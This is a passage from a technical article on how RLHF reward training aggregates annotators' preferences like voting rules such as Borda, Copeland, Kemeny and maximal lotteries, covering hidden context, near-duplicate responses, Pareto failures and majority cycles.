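| Population shares for every pair | Borda order of the population |
| The majority's choice for every pair | Copeland order of the population |
| One person's choice for every pair | Borda and Copeland order of those labels |

Collecting only one label per pair can misrepresent the population. If a developer draws one of the 23 annotators at random for each of the three pairs, there is a 28 per cent chance that C wins both its comparisons, a 27 per cent chance that B does and an 18 per cent chance that A does. In the other 26 per cent of cases, the labels form a cycle and the rewards are equal. The labels therefore contain a Condorcet winner about three quarters of the time, although the 23 annotators as a group don't have one.

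A response can also be the population's Condorcet winner and still lose comparisons in the labelled data. Suppose a response has eight rivals, and 60 per cent of people prefer it to each one. If each comparison gets one label, from a person chosen independently at random, the response wins all eight less than 2 per cent of the time.

When one annotator ranks all the responses to a prompt, as OpenAI's annotators did, the fitted order for that prompt is that person's ranking. But a real reward model also learns from other prompts. If different people judged many similar prompts, their combined labels should roughly match the population shares, and the result should move back towards Borda.

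The theorem is correct, but it explains little of RLHF's success. A simpler explanation is that annotators agree on most comparisons, and when they do, reasonable voting rules tend to give the same answer. Xiao and colleagues themselves call the consistency "largely incidental", because it comes from the cost of hiring a second annotator. They recommend majority labels for developers who can afford several annotators.

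They also question whether a ranking is the right target, since a language model can give different answers on different occasions. They would like the model to give one of two responses 60 per cent of the time if 60 per cent of people prefer it. For larger lists, they suggest training the model to give each response as often as voters rank it first. On the 23 ballots, that means 35 per cent of the time for A, 39 for B and 26 for C. The developer can't calculate these shares from pairwise labels, so would need to collect rankings.

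### Is a preference for broad acceptability a good thing?

Borda tends to favour responses that do fairly well against many others over responses that some people love and others dislike. Halpern and colleagues describe the winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to, and report the usual criticism that such a rule rewards blandness. For a chatbot, this could mean inoffensive answers with little character. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* raises a different objection: a response can win even when a majority prefers another.

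Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example that brings out both sides. In a version with 100 annotators, three responses have these utilities:

| Response | 60 annotators | 30 annotators | 10 annotators | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Y | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

X has the highest average utility and beats both rivals by 60 to 40. But Y beats Z by 90 to 10, so Y's average win rate is 65 per cent against 60 for X, and the reward model ranks Y first. Here Borda's cautious choice leaves people much worse off overall than X would, and a majority prefers X to Y.

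Now suppose X harms the 40 people who dislike it, so that it is worth −20 to them instead of 0. Its average falls to −2, which makes Y the best choice. Yet every annotator still ranks the three responses in the same order as before, so the comparison data are identical. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the order of average utilities, even with unlimited data.

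So whether Borda's caution is an advantage depends on information the annotators never gave. That caution seems more valuable for medical advice, where the wrong answer may seriously harm a minority, than for a request for a poem. Borda and average utility rank responses in the same order if each person's utility is the average plus random variation that is independent and has the same distribution for every response. We would expect roughly this kind of variation from careless mistakes, but not from disputes over values.

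Borda can choose a compromise only if one is among the sampled responses. With only two responses, the majority's preference wins even when the minority has a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families. Training on users' comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

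### Hidden context

The students' family income is an example of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, meaning anything that affects a label but isn't part of the reward model's input. An annotator's identity, mood and reading of the instructions can also be hidden context. The Borda theorem covers every such case, with the hidden contexts as the voters.

They tested the idea on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which annotators judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. A reward model trained on both kinds of label isn't given the standard each annotator applied. In the original data, however, the standard could be guessed from the prompt, because most of the harmlessness prompts were attempts to elicit bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They then trained reward models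 based on Llama-2-7B and tested them on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards). Each pair contained one safe response and one harmful one.

The model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful response higher in 52.4 per cent of pairs. The model trained only on harmlessness labels did so in 3.7 per cent, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The model trained on both sets of labels scored the harmful response higher in 25.1 per cent.

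The researchers' remedy was distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of scores for each response instead of a single one. A wide range suggests that the labels conflict. They then compared responses by a score near the bottom of the range, so that a response rated very helpful by one standard and very harmful by the other would do badly. The better of two versions reduced the rate to 13.4 per cent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent.

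The experiment was a useful demonstration, but the researchers created the conflict by relabelling, and they tested reward models without training a chatbot on them. It also did not directly test the Borda theorem, but a small synthetic experiment in the same paper did, and the scores fitted there followed the Borda count where that differed from average utility.

Later researchers have mostly tried to model the hidden context. *AllotNet* (2026) lists reward models that combine several groups' preferences or infer an unobserved context. Its own method weights several scoring rules based on observed characteristics of the people judging. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether a model can infer a new person's reward function from a few of their choices.

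*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise data can't identify the different types of annotator in a population, and that rankings of three or more responses are needed. Different sets of ballots can produce identical pairwise totals, which is also why those totals can't determine the plurality or instant-runoff winner.

### Building a different rule into the loss

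If the logistic loss leads to Borda, a different loss might lead to a different rule. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes two such losses, one for Kemeny and one for Copeland. Both are smooth, so developers can minimise them with the usual gradient methods.

Write $\Delta$ for the difference between the scores of two responses, and let $\ell$ be 1 if the annotator chose the first and −1 if the annotator chose the second. The Soft Kemeny loss is

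$$\sigma(-\ell\Delta/\tau),$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature that controls how smooth the function is. With a low temperature, the loss is close to 0 when the scores agree with the label and close to 1 when they don't. Adding it up over all labels then counts disagreements, which is what Kemeny minimises. The logistic loss, by contrast, keeps growing as a mistaken gap widens.

An and colleagues prove that as the temperature falls to zero, any limit of the best-fitting scores gives a Kemeny ranking, or the nearest approximation the reward model can represent. The proof assumes that the limiting scores contain no ties and that the best-fitting scores have been found. Finding them may be difficult, because computing a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard and a smooth loss doesn't make it easier. At low temperatures the loss is almost flat around a confident mistake, so gradient methods get little signal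 for correcting it.

The Soft Copeland loss is

$$-\ell\tanh\!\big[k\big(\sigma(\Delta/\tau) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\big] + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\Delta^2.$$

The tanh term levels off, so a bigger lead soon adds almost nothing. The number $k$ controls how quickly this happens, and the last term keeps the scores finite. An and colleagues prove that, for a single pair, the optimal scores rank the majority's choice higher. They also prove that, for fixed scores, a smoothed count of the wins and losses those scores imply approaches the ordinary Copeland count.

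Minimising the loss over several responses doesn't in general give the Copeland order, and neither theorem shows that it does. When $\lambda$ is small, the best gaps between scores are large and the tanh term is almost constant on either side of zero. Each pair then counts in proportion to its majority margin, so the best order is the one that agrees with the most pairwise votes, as under Kemeny's rule. When $\lambda$ is large, the gaps are small, tanh is nearly linear, and the scores are proportional to the sums of margins, as under Borda. On the 23 ballots, where Copeland declares a three-way tie, the loss ranks the responses B, C, A in one case and C, B, A in the other.

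The experiments don't settle the question. An and colleagues used artificial preferences over five, seven or nine alternatives, with a separate score for each alternative. Soft Copeland found the Copeland winner when the majority structure was stable. This doesn't distinguish Copeland from Kemeny, because both rules elect the Condorcet winner when one exists. In the tests with hidden contexts, soft Kemeny always elected the Condorcet winner, while the logistic loss often did not.

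The logistic loss reportedly stayed far from the Kemeny ranking even when the alternatives had a consistent order of utility. This is puzzling because Borda and Kemeny give the same ranking if win rates simply rise with the difference in utility, so the logistic loss should have produced it. The experiments involved no language model, human annotators or policy training.

For a short, fixed list of responses, a developer can choose the voting rule without using a special loss. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the developer can train a model to predict how often each response beats each other one, then apply Borda, Copeland or another pairwise rule to the predictions. The choice of rule is then explicit, and the developer can change it without retraining the predictor.

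## Do a rule's guarantees survive inside a trained reward model?

A reward model has a harder task than a voting rule with a short, fixed list of alternatives. It learns from responses that a language model generated, and it has to score text that nobody has judged. Near-copies among the generated responses can change its scores. Because it applies one formula to all text, it can also rank one response below another even when everyone prefers the first.

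### Near-copies change the scores

The economist Nicolaus Tideman introduced clone independence, the axiom about near-copies, in 1987. The Borda count fails it, and so does ordinary reward training, which follows Borda. Adding B′, a slightly worse paraphrase of B, to the 23 ballots changes the Borda winner from C to B and raises B's fitted reward from 0.06 to 0.58. If the reference model gives all the responses equal probability and $\beta$ is 0.1, the trained policy produces B more than 99 per cent of the time, up from 35 per cent.

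C still loses first place even if the paraphrase is no worse than the original. If the annotators split evenly between B and B′, each gets 35.5 Borda points, against 35 for C and 32 for A.

Generated text is full of such near-copies. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models tend to concentrate their probability on a few kinds of answer, so the same answer appears in many versions that differ in wording, order or length. A developer can merge exact copies before training, but near-copies are harder to find.

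Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapt Tideman's condition to reward models. They assume that one can measure the distance between responses, for example by comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content). A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for every tolerance $\delta > 0$, there is a distance $\varepsilon > 0$ such that adding a response within $\varepsilon$ of an existing one has these results:

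- The two near-copies get rewards within $\delta$ of each other.
- No existing response's reward changes by more than $\delta$.

This is a stricter requirement than Tideman's condition because it protects every score, not just the winner. It applies only when the recorded win rates match the population's, since with scarce data an extra response may add useful information. Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard reward training isn't robust in this sense.

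### Giving near-copies less weight

Their remedy keeps the logistic loss but weights each response by how unusual it is. Imagine drawing points at random from the space of all possible responses and assigning each point to the nearest response on the list. The weight $w(y)$ is the share of points that go to $y$. The weighted loss is

$$-\sum_{y \neq y'} w(y)\,w(y')\,P(y \succ y')\,\log \sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{y} w(y)\,r(y)^2,$$

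where the last term keeps the scores finite.

Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights with responses at three corners of a square, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), which get weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a near-copy of the third response is added at (0.9, 1), it gets a weight of about 0.395, and the original's weight drops to 0.025. The other two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. Together, the original and its near-copy have a weight of about 0.42, close to the 0.375 that the original had alone.

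The fitted scores now rank responses by a weighted average win rate. This is in effect a Borda count in which the opponents are spread evenly over the space of possible responses, regardless of how often the model produces each kind. On the 23 ballots, C returns to first place if B and an equally good copy split B's weight.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method is robust to approximate clones if no annotator's values change sharply between similar responses and annotators choose almost at random between responses they value almost equally. These assumptions exclude the original B′, which all 23 annotators ranked below B. With that B′, B stays ahead of C even after weighting, because B still gets credit for beating B′ every time. A voting rule with Tideman's property would ignore B′ even in this case.

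The method also depends on how the developer measures distance. Halpern and colleagues note that the developer must choose the embedding, the distance measure and the space from which the random points come. Two answers about a medicine that differ only in the dose, 5 milligrams or 50, may have very similar embeddings, although one is dangerous. An answer far from all the others gets a large weight, whether it expresses a neglected point of view or is just an odd piece of text.

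Procaccia and colleagues tried both methods on responses to the prompt "Describe Paris". OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and also played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard training, the highest average reward went to descriptions about romance, but it shifted to descriptions about art after the researchers added near-copies. With the weighted loss, the averages hardly changed. The researchers created the imbalance themselves and used no human annotators, and they say the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is. Each description also appeared in only one comparison, while the theory requires many comparisons of every pair. The researchers suggest grouping similar responses and treating each group as one alternative.

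Some voting rules are unaffected by exact copies, including maximal lotteries, but Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can still change a maximal lottery.

### One formula for every response

If each response's score can be set independently, as assumed so far, the Borda count's guarantees carry over, including Pareto optimality. A real reward model computes all its scores from one set of parameters. This lets it score new text, but it also means that changing one response's score can change others.

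Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study this problem in linear social choice, the model in which each response is a list of features and each voter a list of weights on them. The reward model also learns a weight for each of the $d$ features, and it scores a response $y$ with feature vector $\phi(y)$ by the weighted sum

$$r_\theta(y) = \langle \theta, \phi(y) \rangle = \theta_1\phi_1(y) + \dots + \theta_d\phi_d(y).$$

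The developer sees the voters' rankings but not their weights. Some real reward models also compute their scores roughly linearly. The developer removes the last layer of a language model, uses the output of the remaining layers as features, and trains one new layer on top. But many developers train the features as well, so the linear model is a simplification.

A linear reward can't produce every ranking. With two features, it can produce at most 72 of the 362,880 possible rankings of nine responses. An ordinary voting rule may therefore return a ranking that no choice of weights can reproduce.

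Besides Pareto optimality, Ge and colleagues test an axiom called pairwise majority consistency. If the majority verdicts form a ranking without cycles, and some choice of weights produces that ranking, the axiom requires the reward model to return it. They prove that training a linear reward model can violate both axioms if it minimises a convex loss that never shrinks as a mistake gets worse. This covers the logistic, hinge and exponential losses. More labels don't help, because the proof already assumes that the developer has every voter's complete ranking.

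### How a reward model can overrule everyone

In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) use written principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters in this model. They argue that the linear model suits principles better than people, because there is some evidence that language models represent certain concepts as directions in their internal features.

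Pareto optimality also matters more in this setting. If 40 annotators each have an independent 90 per cent chance of preferring one response, they all agree less than 2 per cent of the time. Three principles with the same chance would all agree 73 per cent of the time.

Hollender and Kraiczy simplify the counterexample of Ge and colleagues from six responses to four. The following example has the same structure. Someone asks a chatbot how to pick a lock, and the developer has every pair of responses compared under each principle. Helpfulness labels count twice as much as harmlessness labels.

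| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 100 | 60 | 0.86 |
| Hints | 20 | 70 | 0.38 |
| Curt refusal | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Polite refusal | 2 | 92 | −0.02 |

The polite refusal is better than the curt one on both principles but gets the lower reward. Both axioms fail here, because helpfulness alone has a majority of the votes and a linear reward could reproduce its ranking, which puts the polite refusal third.

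The fitted reward adds 0.0041 for each point of helpfulness and subtracts 0.0151 for each point of harmlessness. The harmlessness weight is negative because of where the hints fall on the two scales. On every pair except the two refusals, the principles split 2 to 1 in favour of the more helpful response. To match these splits, the hints should score somewhat more than half way from the refusals to the full instructions. They are only a fifth of the way up on helpfulness but two thirds of the way down on harmlessness, so subtracting points for harmlessness moves their score closer to where the loss is lowest. This also lowers the polite refusal's score, but the refusals are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds very little to the loss.

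If the principles agreed about every pair, training could keep increasing the weights until all the scores were in the right order. Disagreement prevents this, because a large gap in reward increases the training loss whenever some labels favor the opposite order. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the result to a limited budget. Pairs that differ a lot, or in a direction that many other pairs share, most influence how it is allocated.

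The weights that cause an error of only 0.02 between two refusals can cause a larger error on new text. Suppose the model later writes a careful explanation of how locks work, which scores 21 for helpfulness and 90 for harmlessness. It is better than the hints on both principles, yet its reward is 0.30 lower. With $\beta$ at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the hints over the explanation by about 20.

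### Majority labels and a repair

Ge and colleagues prove that a linear reward model trained with a loss that penalises only disagreements with the majority satisfies pairwise majority consistency. But it can still violate Pareto optimality, as can every linear rule that uses only which option each majority prefers.

Their proof uses ballots on which the majorities form a consistent ranking that no linear reward can produce, so any ranking the rule returns must reverse some majority. A rule that uses only the winner of each pair can't distinguish a narrow majority from a unanimous one. Whichever ranking it returns, it will return the same one for other ballots with the same majorities, including some on which that ranking reverses a unanimous preference. Without the linear restriction this problem doesn't arise, and Copeland, for example, satisfies both axioms.

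Ge and colleagues therefore propose a rule that uses unanimous preferences as well as majorities. They call it leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, and it works as follows:

1. Give each response its Copeland score, the number of other responses it beats by majority.
2. Find every pair on which all the voters agree, and consider only rankings that respect these preferences and that some choice of weights can produce.
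3. Among the responses that could come first in such a ranking, put the one with the highest Copeland score first.
4. With that place fixed, fill second place in the same way, and continue down the list.

Step 2 always leaves at least one ranking, because each voter's own ranking qualifies. The developer checks whether a response can take a given place by looking for weights $\theta$ that satisfy $r_\theta(a) \geq r_\theta(b) + 1$ for every pair in which $a$ must rank above $b$. This is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. In the lock example, the Copeland scores are 3 for the full instructions, 2 for the hints, 1 for the polite refusal and 0 for the curt one. Some choice of weights produces this order, so the rule returns it.

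The rule satisfies Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. It always puts a response first if more than half of the voters do, and moving the winner up on a ballot never makes it lose. It fails reinforcement for whole rankings, so two groups of voters can produce the same ranking separately but a different one when their ballots are combined. A linear version of Kemeny satisfies reinforcement but fails Pareto optimality, and requiring Pareto optimality makes it fail reinforcement.

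A developer can't ask every annotator about every response. The rule needs only the majority and unanimous preferences, but a sample can't confirm that a preference is unanimous. Even when all annotators prefer one response to another, a single careless label removes the protection for that pair. With 1,000 responses, the developer may have to solve about 500,000 linear programs. The guarantees also cover only the responses on the list. Many sets of weights usually produce the same ranking of those responses, and they may rank new text differently. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and don't claim that the rule outperforms RLHF in practice.

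### Do more flexible reward models help?

The Pareto failure can persist even when the reward model isn't limited to a weighted sum. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the voters linear but allow the reward to be a polynomial of the features. For every fixed degree, they construct a set of responses on which a loss such as the logistic one violates both axioms. They also prove that Pareto optimality can fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two units, if the network's parameters have a suitable upper limit.

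The construction places the responses so that a simple function fits the disputed comparisons as well as any scores could. It includes enough responses to rule out other functions in the class, then adds a near-copy of one response. All the voters prefer one of this pair, but the fitted function prefers the other. The construction uses 8 responses for polynomials of degree 2, 112 for polynomials of degree 10, and 1,683 for a network with ten hidden units.

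These results don't imply that large reward models often overrule unanimous preferences. If a model can score each response in the training data independently, the logistic loss respects Pareto optimality on those responses. A large network trained on a limited dataset may come close to this, but it would still have no guarantee on new text. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that failures also exist for deeper networks and for transformers, the type of network behind language models.

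Hollender and Kraiczy also examine whether better data could restore Pareto optimality. In a linear model, the difference between two responses' feature vectors can be pictured as an arrow. Its direction determines which voters prefer which response, and its length affects how much the comparison influences the loss. They prove that a linear reward satisfies Pareto optimality if the comparisons cover all directions evenly, the arrows all have the same length, and at least two voters differ. The guarantee then holds for every possible pair, including pairs nobody has compared.

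The proof is by contradiction. Suppose all the voters prefer to move in some direction, but the fitted weights $\theta$ assign it a negative reward. We can turn $\theta$ towards that direction, without changing its length, so that it moves closer to every voter's own weights. Because the data distribution is rotationally symmetric, this reduces the loss for every voter, so the original $\theta$ didn't minimise the loss.

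Pareto optimality can fail even when the arrows cover all directions evenly, if they are longer in some directions than in others. The developer can correct the lengths by dividing each arrow by its length before computing the loss. In the lock example, this alone gives both principles a positive weight and ranks the polite refusal above the curt one. Correcting uneven coverage is harder and may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones.

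With equal lengths, a comparison between two paraphrases has as much influence as one between full instructions and a refusal, even though the annotators may have had little reason to prefer either paraphrase. This is a problem when the data contain many near-copies, and it works against the method of Procaccia and colleagues, which gives such comparisons less weight.

Pairwise majority consistency can still fail with perfectly even data, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is always desirable. If 51 per cent of the votes come from one principle and 49 per cent from another, the axiom requires the reward model to follow the first principle completely, and a shift of two percentage points would require it to follow the second. A compromise between the two seems more sensible in many cases.

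### What the reward model can tell apart

A reward model's features also determine which disagreements it can represent. In the earlier example, the sharp joke, the mild joke and the refusal form a cycle of 2 to 1 majorities. If the only feature is whether the response contains a joke, the two jokes must get the same score. Jokes and refusals each win half of their comparisons with each other on average, so the cycle disappears from the data the reward model can use. If the features separate all three responses, the cycle reappears, and no set of scores can reproduce it.

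Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use an example with this structure to divide a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. The first is information lost because the features don't distinguish some responses, and the second is the loss from forcing the remaining preferences into a single set of scores. They prove that as the features become more detailed, a lower bound on the first part falls or stays the same, while a lower bound on the second rises or stays the same. They also prove that training the features together with the scores doesn't guarantee a good balance between the two.

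The experiments used artificial preferences, ratings of jokes, rankings of types of sushi and judgments of chatbot conversations. Small pretrained text encoders represented the items in the real data. As the number of dimensions increased, the first part of the loss fell and the second rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number.

Dong and colleagues conclude that both very simple and very detailed features can be worse than something in between. Their division of the loss doesn't support a conclusion that strong. If the detailed features keep all the information in the simpler ones, the model can still assign any set of scores it could before, so the lowest achievable loss on the full population can't rise. In the joke example, the best scores are equal with either set of features, and the total loss is the same. Any increase in the total must therefore have another cause,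 such as imperfect fitting or limits on the scores. The result is still a useful warning that a reward model with few features may show no sign of a majority cycle among the annotators.

### From a sample to the population

There is a good reason not to make a reward model as flexible as possible, because a very flexible model can fit the annotators in the sample without matching anyone else. *Representative Social Choice*, which also extends Arrow's theorem to samples, calculates how many judgments are enough to prevent this. It treats each judgment as one random person's opinion on one random issue, such as which of two responses is better. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every available set of verdicts agrees with the sample and with the population at rates that differ by no more than $\varepsilon$, provided that the number of judgments is at least

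$$\frac{c}{\varepsilon^2}\, V \left(\log V + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

Here $c$ is a constant and $V$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of issues on which the model could produce every possible pattern of verdicts. For a linear reward with $d$ features, $V$ is $d$. Halving the permitted error takes a little over four times as many judgments. If the developer chooses the verdicts that agree with the most judgments in the sample, the agreement between those verdicts and the population is within $2\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

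This guarantee concerns average agreement, so it doesn't rule out a reversed unanimous preference. It also requires random samples of both people and issues, which a few dozen contractors judging prompts from a company's early users don't provide. For large neural networks, such bounds are usually too loose for a developer to use in deciding how much data to collect. But the formula shows why the Pareto failures are hard to avoid. A small $V$ lets a reward model generalise from few judgments, but the same restriction can force it to reverse a preference that everyone shares.

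### Evidence from real reward models

The evidence for these failures is mostly proofs. Ge and colleagues, and Hollender and Kraiczy, construct cases in which the result contradicts a unanimous preference, but neither group reports one in a deployed reward model. The Paris experiment used simulated annotators, and Dong and colleagues measured loss on small encoders without checking for violations of Pareto optimality. How often either failure occurs in commercial systems is therefore uncertain.

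A developer could test for sensitivity to near-copies by adding paraphrases of some training responses, having annotators judge them, retraining the reward model and measuring how far the other responses' scores move. To test for Pareto failures, the developer could collect pairs in which every principle favors the same response and count how often the reward model scores the other one higher.

Some reversals would be ordinary prediction errors. The reward models for InstructGPT, for example, predicted only about 72 per cent of their own annotators' choices. To distinguish these errors from reversals caused by combining the principles, the developer could train a separate reward model on each principle's labels. If all of these models rank a pair correctly and the combined model reverses it, the combination is the likely cause.

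## What can training do when majorities run in a cycle?

A reward model gives each response a single score, so it cannot reproduce a majority cycle. Training has to either overrule one of the majorities or stop relying on a single score per response. How much this matters depends on how often majorities cycle, and on whether the cycle includes the responses with the best claim to win.

### Cycles under random rankings

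Theorists usually start with annotators who rank responses at random, with every order equally likely. Three such annotators produce a cycle over three responses 5.6 per cent of the time. For a very large group the figure is 8.8 per cent. In a large group, A's margin over B and A's margin over C behave like two normally distributed variables with a correlation of 1/3, so the chance that A beats both is

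$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{\arcsin(1/3)}{2\pi} \approx 0.304.$$

B and C each have the same chance, so the chance of a cycle is 1 − 3 × 0.304, or about 0.088. With four responses, the same method gives an 18 per cent chance that there is no Condorcet winner. With nine, the most that InstructGPT's annotators ranked at once, the chance is 45 per cent.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with at least three annotators and random rankings, the chance of a cycle somewhere among the responses approaches 1 exponentially fast as responses are added. For example, 300 responses can be split into 100 separate groups of three. With three annotators, each group independently has a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle, so the chance that none of them does is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3 per cent.

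Random rankings are an extreme case, because they describe a population with no shared opinion. Liu and colleagues also generated populations by randomly drawing the share of people who hold each of the six possible rankings of three responses, which often gives some rankings a clear lead. About 6 per cent of these populations had a cycle.

They also extend the theorem to the Luce model, which allows some responses to be more popular than others. Each annotator builds a ranking from the top down, picking each next response with probability proportional to its fixed weight. As long as the weights stay between two fixed limits, cycles still become almost certain as the number of responses grows.

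This second theorem is less damaging to reward models than it sounds. In the Luce model, two thirds of the population prefer a response to one with half its weight. The population's preferences therefore fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and its majorities always favor the response with more weight, so they can't form a cycle. The cycles appear because a small panel ranks a very long list, so chance decides some of the panel's majorities. A developer who found such a cycle could resolve it by asking more people.

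A cycle may also be harmless if a response outside it beats all the others. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them with between 51 and 53 per cent of the votes. They therefore calculate separately how often such a response, called a Condorcet winner, exists. With three annotators, the chance falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of responses, so a Condorcet winner is about a tenth as likely in a list a hundred times longer. Simulations in which one response had a larger weight than the rest matched the predicted rate.

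Evidence of cycles in real votes is limited. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 paper by Kurrild-Klitgaard that found cyclic preferences in real data, and Holliday and Pacuit know of cycles in some large elections, but neither source gives a general rate at which cycles occur.

### Cycles among measures, models and people

Some recent studies have looked for cycles in AI evaluation, where the voters are often not people. Gordienko and colleagues treated measures such as accuracy and speed as voters ranking language models, and found cycles in 51 of 57 benchmark subjects. On questions about formal logic, for example, GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, Qwen1.5 was the fastest and GPT-3.5 gave the shortest answers. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two.

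The 51 subjects are those in which the search found at least one cycle. Twenty-three models form 1,771 groups of three, and the researchers tried several combinations of measures, so a subject could be among the 51 even if cycles were rare in it.

Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP*, found no cycles in a much smaller test. Four language models judged how firmly Japanese companies had committed themselves in 253 answers to investors. The voters were 45 evaluation settings, which combined five versions of the instructions, three sampling temperatures and three accuracy measures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat each of the other models in a majority of settings. That made it the Condorcet winner, which can't be part of a cycle, so only the other three models could have formed one. The absence of a cycle in a single group of three is weak evidence about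 how common cycles are.

A language model's own choices can also be inconsistent. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly asked seven open-weight models which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, which of two American cities was larger and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the researchers varied the wording, the order of the two items and their labels. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

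The researchers tested whether random error around a single ranking could explain such results. Under that explanation, a language model that usually chose A over B and B over C would choose A over C at least as often as it made either of those choices. They rejected this explanation in nearly all cases. A statistical model with several hidden rankings, one of which applies at each choice, often predicted the answers better. On the sacrifice question, fitting the answers took the equivalent of 3.9 rankings for GPT-OSS 20B and one for Gemma 4 31B, but on jokes it took 3.1 for Gemma.

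Some of these rankings may reflect different ways of guessing rather than conflicting values, since OLMo 3 7B needed the equivalent of 4.9 rankings for city populations, a question with correct answers. The test can also detect an inconsistency where there is no majority cycle. Suppose a model chooses A over B and B over C 70 per cent of the time each, but A over C only 60 per cent of the time. Random error around a single ranking can't explain that drop, but the model's majority choices still rank A first, B second and C third.

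The same caution applies to two results from human data, neither of which is a count of majority cycles. Chawla and colleagues fitted their model to human answers to the sacrifice question and needed the equivalent of 2.6 rankings, which suggests that the answers reflect several groups of people or several standards. Dong and colleagues measured how poorly a single score fits human preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot conversations. Direct counts of cycles in human feedback on chatbots are hard to find.

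Cycles are hard to count in ordinary training data. To find a cycle among three responses, a developer needs many people to judge all three pairs, but most datasets have only one or a few labels per pair. Even with 100 labels per pair, the standard error is five percentage points, so a true majority of 55 per cent is only one standard error from an even split. Until someone collects suitable data, there is no good estimate of how often annotators' majorities cycle.

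### A lottery that no other lottery beats

A developer can avoid choosing which majority to overrule by letting the model give different responses with different probabilities. These probabilities form a maximal lottery if no other lottery has a positive expected majority margin against them. Germain Kreweras proposed the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984.

The definition is easiest to understand as a game. Two players each name a response without seeing the other's choice, and the player whose response wins the majority vote takes points equal to the margin from the other. On the 23 ballots used earlier, A beats B by 1, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 7. The game is like rock-paper-scissors, except that some wins are worth more points than others, and a player who always names the same response will lose to an opponent who notices. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities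 for choosing among the responses at random that never loses on average, whatever the opponent does.

Write $p(x)$ for the probability of response $x$ and $M(x,y)$ for the margin of $x$ over $y$. A computer can find the lottery by solving a linear program:

$$\max_{p,\,v} \; v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_x p(x)\,M(x,y) \ge v \;\text{ for every } y, \qquad \sum_x p(x) = 1, \qquad p(x) \ge 0.$$

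Here $v$ is the worst expected margin against any response. Its maximum is always 0, because both players have the same options and neither can guarantee a positive expected margin. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, so the method is practical for a short, fixed list of responses.

For the 23 ballots, the solution gives A a probability of 3/11, B 7/11 and C 1/11. Checking it against each response in turn gives:

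| Opponent | Expected margin of the lottery |
|---|---|
| A | 7/11 × (−1) + 1/11 × 7 = 0 |
| B | 3/11 × 1 + 1/11 × (−3) = 0 |
| C | 3/11 × (−7) + 7/11 × 3 = 0 |

An opponent who mixes these responses also gets an average of 0, so no lottery beats this one.

In a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. B is the most likely because the largest margin, 7, is between C and A. C, the Borda winner, is the least likely. This makes sense in the game, since B loses only to A and C's large margin over A discourages the opponent from playing A, but it is harder to justify to the annotators who supported C.

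### What the lottery keeps and what it loses

Maximal lotteries are Condorcet consistent. If one response beats every other, any lottery that sometimes picks another response has a negative expected margin against the winner, so the maximal lottery picks the winner with probability 1. In the earlier example with five annotators, it always picks A, the majority's favourite, while ordinary reward training favours C.

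When there is no Condorcet winner, the lottery still excludes weak responses. Liu and colleagues prove that it gives positive probability only to responses in the smallest group whose members all beat every response outside it. If there are also no tied pairs, the lottery mixes at least three responses.

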